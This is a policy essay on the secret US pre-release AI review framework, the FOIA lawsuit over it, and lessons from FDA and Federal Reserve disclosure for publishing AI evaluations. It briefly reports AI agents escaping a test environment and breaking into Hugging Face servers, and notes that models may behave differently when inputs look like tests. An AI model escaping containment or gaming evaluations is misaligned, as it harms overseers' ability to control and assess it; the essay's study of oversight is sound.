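CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. The first two agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published some assessments, though the agreements did not require it to.

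Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, shifted the work towards the security agencies. It gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The first was to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber abilities, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the trusted partners that would receive it early.

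The order calls the testing process classified but does not call the framework classified, and much of the later dispute is about that difference.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, not the date the model goes on sale. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could send the model to partners on 31 March and launch it later. An earlier draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

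Within about a week of the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among them and describes the halt as lasting until the government had implemented the order. The deadline for the framework passed on 1 August, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

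Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and shared the administration's worry about foreign governments stealing technology. But he thought publishing test results helped researchers outside government, and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited reports in which CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

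### How voluntary the review was

The framework cannot be read as requiring a licence or permit to release a new model, because the order's section on new models does not authorise such a requirement. But the order leaves the government's other powers unchanged, and officials used one of them ten days later.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent a directive to Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the framework, the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the directive led to a worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleges that officials had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but the Congressional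 Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to organisations government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The bureau lifted all its controls on the two models on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request and without any public order, to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

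These events came before the framework was complete, so they do not show how officials have applied it. They also do not show that anyone threatened a developer for declining a review. But any developer deciding whether to take part knew that the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market in an hour and a half, so it might have volunteered even if it thought the review was pointless.

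Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gave developers another reason for caution. After the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin blocked the label on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The label was unrelated to the framework, but the ruling makes fears of arbitrary treatment more credible. It also shows that a company can refuse the government and win in court, at least when it knows what officials have done to it and why.

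### A finished framework and a request to see it

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. When asked about unclassified materials, the official said that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

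Some of the contents soon leaked. According to press reports that Protect Democracy cited in court, the framework defines a covered model as a closed system whose advanced abilities could threaten national security, but it does not clearly define either part of that description. It does not apply to developers of open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review. During that time, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it, with access restricted even for the developer's employees.

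On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The group requested expedited processing, which FOIA allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the agencies had produced a record by 1 September, when the group sued.

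The group argued that the matter was urgent because the information would become outdated. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may involve decisions under the framework that the public can no longer influence by the time a court rules. The group also cited an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the attack within about six weeks. But researchers working on defences could not find out whether the government's review tested for this kind of escape, or whether their own fixes conflicted with what the government wanted.

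Groups on both the left and the right objected to the secrecy. In a letter to the president on 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked him to release the framework, though they accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold parts of it. They included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Their main economic argument was that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would help those companies keep their lead over smaller and open-source developers.

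That advantage over smaller developers of closed models is plausible, because they may have to prepare for a review without knowing what it involves. An advantage over open-source developers is less clear, because they are reportedly exempt from the review. Open-source developers could still lose out if their competitors' customers get early access to a model that finds software flaws and they do not.

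Protect Democracy was more worried about abuse. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's website, Allen (2026) accused the administration of using its regulatory power to set companies against one another for favourable treatment. In its complaint, the group raised the possibility that officials were choosing trusted partners through favouritism or undue influence. It offered no example, and could hardly have found one without knowing who the partners were.

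The administration's brief public defence, as summarised in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, was that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. This is a good reason to protect the tests, but the critics had not asked for them. The government gave its reasons for withholding the other records only when the lawsuit required it to.

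### Sixty pages withheld in full

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the four agencies, released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the text redacted. He learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

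On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records giving the legal authority for both programmes. The government answered on 30 October, on behalf of all four agencies, that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite a September agreement with the group.

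With the letter came a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the exemption that supposedly covers it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security; a law on sharing cyber-threat information; privileged government communications |
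| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 | Privileged communications, including discussion of legal authorities with government lawyers |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | National security; the same cyber law; names derived from companies' confidential customer lists |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government said that statute was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government. Exemption 5 was at issue in *Sears*. The index listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

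Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. Protect Democracy made its main arguments two months before the letter, so it was anticipating the government's grounds and could not reply to them point by point.

### The threshold and the text around it

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the threshold, because attackers could learn from a precise one which ability officials fear most. Protect Democracy told the court it was not seeking classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the threshold is not at issue in the lawsuit.

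Keeping the threshold secret still creates a problem for developers. A company cannot work out from public sources whether its model is covered, so it has to ask, and the order requires officials to share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can decline to take part, but that protects it only if the review is truly voluntary. Officials could ease this problem without revealing the threshold if they described in general terms which abilities count and privately gave each developer the reasons for their assessment.

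The seven-page framework is harder to treat as a national security secret. In August the White House official seemed to regard it as unclassified, but by October the government was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document in between, or the White House official may have been careless. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification let officials classify a document after someone had requested it, but a senior official had to be involved and consider that document individually. It also barred them from classifying documents to hide a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment.

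Exemption 1 covers the framework only if officials classified it properly. If they did, Protect Democracy has given up its claim to the document it most wants, because the group has said it does not want classified information.

Some passages may deserve protection, since details of where the government keeps an unreleased model and who can access it would help a thief. But the public executive order already describes the framework's three functions and the 30-day limit. Releasing a passage that repeats them could hardly cause grave damage, yet the government claims that it cannot separate out any part that would be safe to release. American courts generally let an agency withhold even leaked information until the government itself has officially disclosed it.

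The government's other two grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The 2015 cyber law protects information that companies share with the government about threats and defences. Officials wrote the framework, so the law would seem to cover it only where it reproduces information a company gave them.

Exemption 5 protects advice that comes before a decision, but the framework's title sounds final and the White House describes it as complete. If officials now apply it to developers, *Sears* suggests it is working law. The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which covers confidential advice to the president and can protect final documents. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* notes that courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than the others.

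It still has limits. In *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers. The White House discussed the AI framework with private companies, so it is harder to call the text a confidential communication between the president and his staff. The government may be entitled to black out parts of the framework, but its stated reasons do not justify withholding all seven pages.

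### Who gave the government this power

Protect Democracy also wanted to know which law allows the executive branch to run the review. The government identified only one record on this point, the draft executive order of 24 May. It withheld the draft as privileged and because it included discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice.

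This is a fairly convincing reason for withholding a draft. The draft may contain proposals the president rejected and the kind of candid advice the privilege exists to protect. It is unclear whether the May draft with the 90-day review period is the same document.

However, withholding the draft leaves the public without an explanation of the government's legal authority. The signed order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", without naming a statute. The government may not need a special statute to invite companies to a voluntary review. But if officials use export controls to keep a model off the market during the review, they need a law that allows this, and the companies they restrict need to know which law it is so they can challenge the restriction.

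The government could keep its lawyers' advice confidential and still publish a short statement of the framework's legal basis, though FOIA does not require it to write one.

Courts sometimes reject privilege claims over legal advice. In autumn 2026, a federal judge rejected the government's claims of attorney-client and deliberative process privilege in a separate lawsuit over a memo justifying American strikes on boats, CBS News reports. The judge had not yet decided whether presidential privilege applied.

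### The names of the trusted partners

The 28 messages make up most of the withheld pages. They are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework's date, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them.

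The government has better reasons for withholding the names than for withholding the framework. A company's customer list is a standard example of confidential business information, and competitors could use it to poach customers. The names could also help attackers. A hacker who wanted an unreleased model might find it easier to steal from a hospital network with early access than from the model's developer, and could assume that organisations missing from the list had not yet fixed the flaws the model had found.

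Those dangers shrink once the model is on general sale. The government could then name the partners, unless a company showed that disclosure would still harm its business. Some partners might not object, and might even advertise their early access to reassure customers.

Protect Democracy argues that companies left off the list of partners cannot find out why, and that the partners' competitors do not know what advantage they are missing. Open-source developers, whose software many other products depend on, seem to have no way to apply. A published rule for choosing partners, such as giving priority to operators of power grids and hospitals, would reveal no customer's name and would let outsiders object if it favoured the wrong organisations.

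If officials took the names from customer lists, the leading developers' existing customers had a better chance of early access than other organisations. Using these lists may have been the quickest way to find organisations able to use the model. But it also supports the coalition's worry about incumbents, because a small utility with good reason to want early access could miss out if it bought its AI from another company.

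Even a complete set of criteria would not prove that officials had followed them. Someone outside the programme would have to compare the list with the criteria, and a congressional committee could do this without publishing the names.

### Test results that no longer appear

None of the 30 records is described as a test result, and Protect Democracy did not ask for results. The earlier instruction to CAISI ended public access to those results.

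A blanket halt to publication is hard to defend. Officials have good reason to withhold working attacks and unfixed flaws, but CAISI had already shown that it could publish useful findings without fully disclosing its methods. The reasons for secrecy are especially weak for open models such as DeepSeek's. Anyone can download and test them, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's goodwill to get access, and American businesses gained from its warnings about them.

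The administration could argue that it is now compiling classified information about what models can do, and that publishing a series of scores would let foreign governments work out some of it. But UK AISI has published results for some of the same companies' models. In December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack, which revealed at least as much as a general score from CAISI would have. Unless the American results contain something more sensitive, withholding them mainly makes Americans rely on a British institute for a government assessment of American models.

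Officials may also have interests beyond safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after the order on model testing, President Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. An official who reads a worrying test result may therefore work for an agency that wants to use the ability it describes. This is a reason for someone outside the agency to see the results, even if the agency would not hide a danger.

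### American testers first, British testers later

The request about British testing in September shows what outsiders lose when they cannot see the rules. An official explained the request as a way to secure American systems first. This resembles the sequence in the order, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it.

But outsiders could not tell whether the framework treats UK AISI as a trusted partner, or covers foreign testers at all. Protect Democracy had complained weeks earlier that the White House would not disclose whether any foreign government would get early access. Officials may have based the September request on a written rule, or they may have improvised it. The administration's reported change of course in October did not make this clear.

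A short head start for American agencies is easy to defend, especially if they use it to repair important systems, but less so when it stops the British institute from testing a model before launch. The institute's findings can help a developer fix safeguards that protect Americans too, and two governments may find different faults in the same model. If the White House had published a rule giving American testers the first 30 days, British officials could have planned around it or argued for parallel tests, but instead they had to deal with a private request to two companies.

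### What Congress could change

Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with a law. The Congressional Research Service identified two proposals in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require pre-deployment evaluations of certain models. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would outline frameworks for transparency, assessment, and security testing of frontier models.

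The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. Making the review compulsory would remove the first problem, but would not by itself give the public any information. Congress would also have to require officials to publish the rules and report how they had used them.

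Congress already had some leverage over GOLD EAGLE. Companies that share information through the programme appear to rely on legal protections in the 2015 cyber law, which were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. A senior official acknowledged that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Congress could have demanded to see the programme's terms before renewing the protections. It had no comparable deadline to use as leverage over the review framework, which the executive branch set up without a new statute and can change without telling Congress.

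The amended Case Act offers a model for a reporting duty. Congress could require officials to send it the government's agreements with AI developers and identify the legal authority for each one. The threshold could go in a classified annex, and the law could set a deadline for naming trusted partners. The reporting failures under the Case Act suggest that Congress should also have someone outside the responsible agencies check that the reports are complete.

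## Drug reviews and bank stress tests that were opened to the public

Most warnings about what would happen if officials published more about AI tests are predictions. Two American regulators faced similar warnings and later disclosed more anyway. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, used to publish its general standards but keep its refusals confidential. The Federal Reserve published each large bank's stress test result but not the full models behind it.

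### Why the FDA kept its refusals confidential

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the problems and often suggests fixes, and the company can do more work and apply again. Until 2025, the agency generally held that it could not release letters about unapproved drugs under FOIA or its own regulations, according to *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025). The regulations treated even the existence of an application as confidential.

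The main reason for keeping the letters confidential was commercial. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on a law firm's drug regulation blog, Karst and Torrente (2015) argued that competitors would use the letters, just as they already watched a public register of trials for signs of what their rivals were doing. A company that learned why a rival's drug had failed could avoid the same mistake without paying to discover it. The FDA later cited this effect as a reason to publish, because companies that couldn't learn from each other's refusals kept making similar mistakes.

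An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish its letters as it issued them. Companies replied that the law protected the confidential information in the letters, and the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, also considered publication and decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes his later explanation that the problem "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources". The agency would have had to review every letter and redact the trade secrets.

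### What companies left out of their announcements

While the letters were secret, investors and patients depended on the companies' own accounts of them. In 2015 Peter Lurie, an FDA associate commissioner, and five colleagues published a study in the medical journal *BMJ* that compared those accounts with the letters. They divided 61 letters that the agency had sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into 687 statements about what was wrong with the applications. They looked for a press release about each letter and checked whether it covered the same points. To protect the companies, they reported only totals and did not name any drug.

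The companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18 percent), and another 13 press releases did not match anything in the letter. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, gives the other main results:

| What the FDA told the company | How often a press release covered it |
|---|---|
| Any problem with the application | 93 of 687 statements (14%) |
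| A problem with how well the drug worked | 30 of 191 statements (16%) |
| A problem with safety | 22 of 150 statements (15%) |
| The company needed to run a new trial for safety or efficacy | 19 of 32 letters (59%) |
| More patients had died among those taking the drug | 1 of 7 letters |

Karst and Torrente objected that the researchers had not shown how many of the 687 points mattered to investors. The objection is fair for the 14 percent figure, since nobody expects a press release to list every question about a factory. It is much less convincing for the last two rows, because a company that has to run another trial may face years of delay, and extra deaths are about the most important thing a patient could learn about a drug. Karst and Torrente also pointed out that the FDA was studying a policy it wanted to change. Outsiders could not check its count because the letters were still confidential.

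Companies disclosed even less when outsiders had less reason to expect news. The FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter when it finds an application too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 5 percent of the reasons in them. Investors often know roughly when the FDA will decide on a drug, so they will worry if a company says nothing after that date. They are less likely to notice when the agency turns an application away at the start. This fits Dye's theory that companies can hide bad news more easily when nobody knows they have any.

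### What happened when the FDA published the letters

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, calling this "radical transparency". But Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of the letters were already on the agency's website. The FDA made a more important change on 4 September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

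The agency did not publish everything in them. Wicks and Butler (2025) found in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that it left most of the clinical and statistical criticism readable but blacked out most of the criticism of product quality, which can reveal how a company makes a drug. The GAO's chatbot report similarly left out the prompts that worked.

Investment analysts liked the new policy. Several told BioSpace in April 2026 that companies had become more forthcoming (*FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). One company, Disc Medicine, published its own letter when it announced that the FDA had refused to approve its drug. But this evidence consists of impressions and examples. One of the analysts, Ritu Baral, had not seen a formal study of the policy's effects, and nobody seems to have repeated Lurie's comparison using newer letters.

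The objections came from drug companies and their lawyers. Capricor, which was developing a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, complained that the FDA had published its rejection letter without warning and had misinterpreted its data. On 20 April 2026 an unnamed drugmaker petitioned the agency to stop publishing the letters. BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* reports that, if the FDA refused, the petitioner wanted it to notify each company first and give it 10 days to object. The petition also claimed that some letters had revealed applications that the companies had never announced.

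The petitioner's most serious claim was that an unredacted letter to one company, Immedica Pharma, had given competitors "a roadmap" to FDA approval. This claim is about how competitors could use the letter and isn't evidence that any have done so. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, argued at a conference in June that publication broke the agency's own rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, also reports the concern that publication could hinder discussion between the agency and companies. That concern is plausible but harder to test, because the public can't see whether a company has become more guarded in private.

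The legal objection had more effect. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters was "just not legal", because the regulations still kept the existence of an unannounced application confidential. According to BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), the agency proposed to change that regulation and asked Congress for explicit power to publish. It had also stopped releasing new letters in April but confirmed this only in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days after confirming the halt, it posted 14 more letters.

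In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause in publishing the letters. But by 2 December the agency had posted letters it had sent that month to Capricor, which it had refused a second time, and to Summit Therapeutics. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) advised companies to write their press releases as if investors would soon read the letter too. Companies can't be sure of that while the agency keeps pausing and resuming disclosure, so the policy's effect on honesty probably depends on making it permanent.

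### A European court asks for proof of harm

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) releases the clinical trial reports themselves, which are more detailed. In 2014 PTC Therapeutics received a conditional authorisation for a medicine, which it had to renew each year. A competitor then asked the EMA for a clinical study report from PTC's application, and this request led to the agency's most important court case. The agency consulted PTC and decided to release the report with some redactions, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*.

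PTC sued in the EU's General Court, lost, and appealed to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the court, recommended setting the judgment aside, but the Court ruled for the EMA in January 2020. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that a company objecting to disclosure must identify the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would damage its commercial interests, and cannot rely on a general presumption that the whole report is confidential.

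PTC also argued that a report combining published and unpublished data could give a competitor a roadmap for developing a rival product faster. Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* notes that the Court rejected this argument, even though the person requesting the report was a competitor. An American drugmaker could answer that PTC's medicine was already on the market, while the FDA's letters concern drugs that are not. This difference affects how much harm a company can prove, but the company should still have to prove it.

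In 2016, the EMA also began publishing trial reports without waiting for requests. It suspended most of that work from late 2018 until 2023, largely because Brexit had forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. As at the FDA, preparing documents for release was a practical obstacle, largely unrelated to whether publishing them was harmful.

### Why regulators published the first bank stress tests

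Bank supervisors normally keep their examinations confidential, because depositors who read that a bank is weak may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. They made an exception in 2009, when investors knew that some large American banks might fail but could not tell which. The Federal Reserve and other regulators published estimates of how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose in a deeper recession, and how much capital (money from shareholders that absorbs losses) it would need to survive.

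On 24 April the regulators published their method and gave the banks their results in private, planning to publish the results about 10 days later. In *Should bank stress test results be public?*, Hennessey (2009), who had just left his job as a White House economic adviser, weighed a small chance of a panic against a much larger chance of better-informed markets, and favoured release. He also doubted that officials could keep the results secret for 10 days. On 7 May the regulators announced that 10 of the 19 banks needed a combined $75 billion in capital. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors.

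Publication can calm lenders or frighten them, depending on what they already believe. Suppose sound banks never fail, weak banks fail 40 percent of the time, and lenders will fund a bank only if its chance of failing seems to be at most 10 percent. In normal times, lenders think that 2 banks in 10 are weak but don't know which. Each bank then seems 8 percent likely to fail, and all 10 get funding. Naming the weak banks would make those two lose their funding. In a crisis, lenders think that 4 in 10 are weak, so each bank seems 16 percent likely to fail and none gets funding. Naming the weak banks would then allow the other six to get funding. The four weak banks would still need a rescuer, which is why the government's promise mattered.

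Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, reviewed the theory and identified four costs of disclosure:

- Banks that do not know which of them will suffer losses can agree to share the risk, but once the results are public, the strong ones have no reason to.
- Bank managers may make worse decisions in order to look good in the test.
- Lenders may overreact to bad news, with each one withdrawing money because it expects the others to.
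- Traders may do less research of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

They still concluded that disclosure was beneficial overall, because it made the financial system more stable.

The evidence from 2009 mostly supports the supporters of publication. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) studied how the 19 banks' share prices responded and found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors expected. The results therefore gave investors new information and hurt some banks, but did not cause the run that opponents had feared. The effect of publication can't be separated from the effect of the government's promise of capital, and 19 banks in one crisis is a small sample.

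Publishing test results helps only if the test is credible. In July 2010 European supervisors announced that only 7 of 91 banks had failed their stress test. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Regulators have also withheld results in a crisis without causing a panic. In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to publish only combined results for extra tests of how banks would cope with the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti warned in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that anything short of full transparency risked instability. The Fed went ahead and no run followed, though it was also supporting financial markets on an enormous scale.

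### The fight over the Federal Reserve's secret models

Stress tests became annual, and their results helped set how much capital each large bank had to hold. The Fed published the hypothetical recession it used, but for years it withheld many details of the models used to estimate the banks' losses, because it worried that banks would tailor their portfolios to the models.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans, half to homebuyers and half to businesses, and each kind would lose 5 percent in a recession. The Fed's model wrongly predicts losses of 3 percent on home loans and 6 percent on business loans, for a total of $4.5 billion. If the bank knew this, it could lend only to homebuyers. That would cut its predicted loss, and the capital it needed to cover that loss, to $3 billion, while its real expected loss stayed at $5 billion. If every bank did the same, a fall in house prices could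 hurt them all at once.

According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra recommended keeping the stress-test models secret so that banks would not "study to the test". They also recommended disclosing each bank's risks in detail, by type of asset, country and maturity, which would let investors see whether a bank had rearranged its portfolio to pass.

Banks objected that secret models determined how much capital they had to hold, and that they could not check the models for mistakes. In December 2024, a group of trade associations sued the Fed. According to a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they claimed that the Fed was violating their members' right to due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to seek public comment on their rules.

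In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models' equations, variables and assumptions, and to ask for public comments on them. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Another governor, Stephen Miran, supported the proposal because disclosure and public comment would bring scrutiny that the stress test had not faced, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

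The Fed mostly used its existing models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). It also left banks' test-based capital requirements unchanged until 2027 (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026).

On 30 September 2026 the board approved the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. It expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count whichever causes the bigger loss, which should make it harder for those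 banks to prepare for just one.

Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the Fed relying on one that lacked credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. It is too early to know whether he is right. Banks had little to gain from tailoring their portfolios to the 2026 test, because it did not change their requirements. The 2027 test will provide the first useful evidence, but researchers will still have to distinguish banks that gamed the models from banks that changed their lending for ordinary reasons.

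### How much of this applies to AI

The FDA's experience is most relevant to what companies say about their own tests. A system card is longer than a press release, but the company chooses what to include in both, and OpenAI's card for Astra left out an unfavourable comparison. UK AISI could do a study like Lurie's by counting how many of its own findings appeared in developers' system cards. Like Lurie's team, it could publish the totals without naming a company or describing an attack.

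The drug and bank cases are much weaker evidence of whether developers would refuse to be tested. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it has to keep applying however much it dislikes publicity. Large banks cannot opt out of stress tests either, but a developer unhappy with UK AISI can decline to submit its next model.

These regulators also have more settled methods. Drug companies usually choose the main measure of success before a trial begins, and reviewers have decades of experience judging the results. AI evaluators often have to build new tests as models become too capable for the old ones, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A published AI result is therefore easier to misread, and the Irish banks show the risk of publishing a reassuring one. But secrecy doesn't make a poor test more accurate. *Disclosure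 of Stress Test Results* (2015) even predicts, using a theoretical model of bank examinations, that disclosure is best when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate.

The biggest difference between drug reviews and AI evaluations is that publishing a drug refusal rarely helps anyone cause harm, while publishing a working jailbreak may. Bank stress tests are a closer comparison, because publishing a bank's weakness can cause the bank to fail. In 2009 regulators reduced that danger by telling the banks their results and arranging a source of capital before they told the public. An AI evaluator can similarly give a developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but this doesn't help if people have already downloaded the model.

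The Fed's decision to publish its stress-test models is not a good reason to publish AI test questions. To exploit a stress-test model, a bank has to change its actual loans, which costs money and is visible to supervisors. A developer can train an AI model on leaked questions much more cheaply, and outsiders may never find out. The Fed's models are more like an AI evaluator's scoring rules and thresholds, which are harder to exploit without the questions.

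Companies in both industries wanted to see the rules that officials applied to them, but drug companies did not want the public to see their failures. The unpublished US framework for AI gives some developers roughly this arrangement, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft that the public has never seen. Any developer outside that group could make the banks' complaint about fairness if officials used the framework to delay its model. The banks could sue because the Fed's test had legal consequences for them, but a developer in a voluntary review might struggle to show that officials had required it to do anything.

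## Accountability without full publication

Evaluators can let outsiders check a test without publishing everything. They can delay publication, remove the dangerous parts, or show the full record to someone with clearance. They can also seal a secret rule in advance so that nobody can change it unnoticed. These arrangements reveal different information, and most of them depend on someone keeping a promise.

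### Publishing on a deadline

Delayed publication has a long record in software security. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix each one. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes when the 90 days run out.

The deadline seems to work. Makers had fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws the team reported under it between 2019 and 2021, and the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. But makers may have sped up for other reasons, and they probably take Google more seriously than they would a small non-profit.

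In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces each report after about a week. It names the maker and the product and gives the date the 90 days end, but does not describe the flaw. Customers learn that a problem exists and when to ask about it, while attackers gain very little. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that it had reported a serious jailbreak in a particular model.

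Jailbreaks differ from ordinary flaws in two ways that affect when to publish. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, so the extra 30 days are mostly unnecessary. But the same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, so an evaluator has to warn those companies before publishing. Otherwise, one developer's quick repair could lead to publication while its competitors' models are still vulnerable.

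Other secrets need different triggers for disclosure. An evaluator can reveal on launch day that it tested a model and what it found. But a model may never launch, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the rule also needs a deadline, such as six months after the test. Test questions can stay secret until the evaluator retires them, if it must review the set every year or two and say whether it is still in use.

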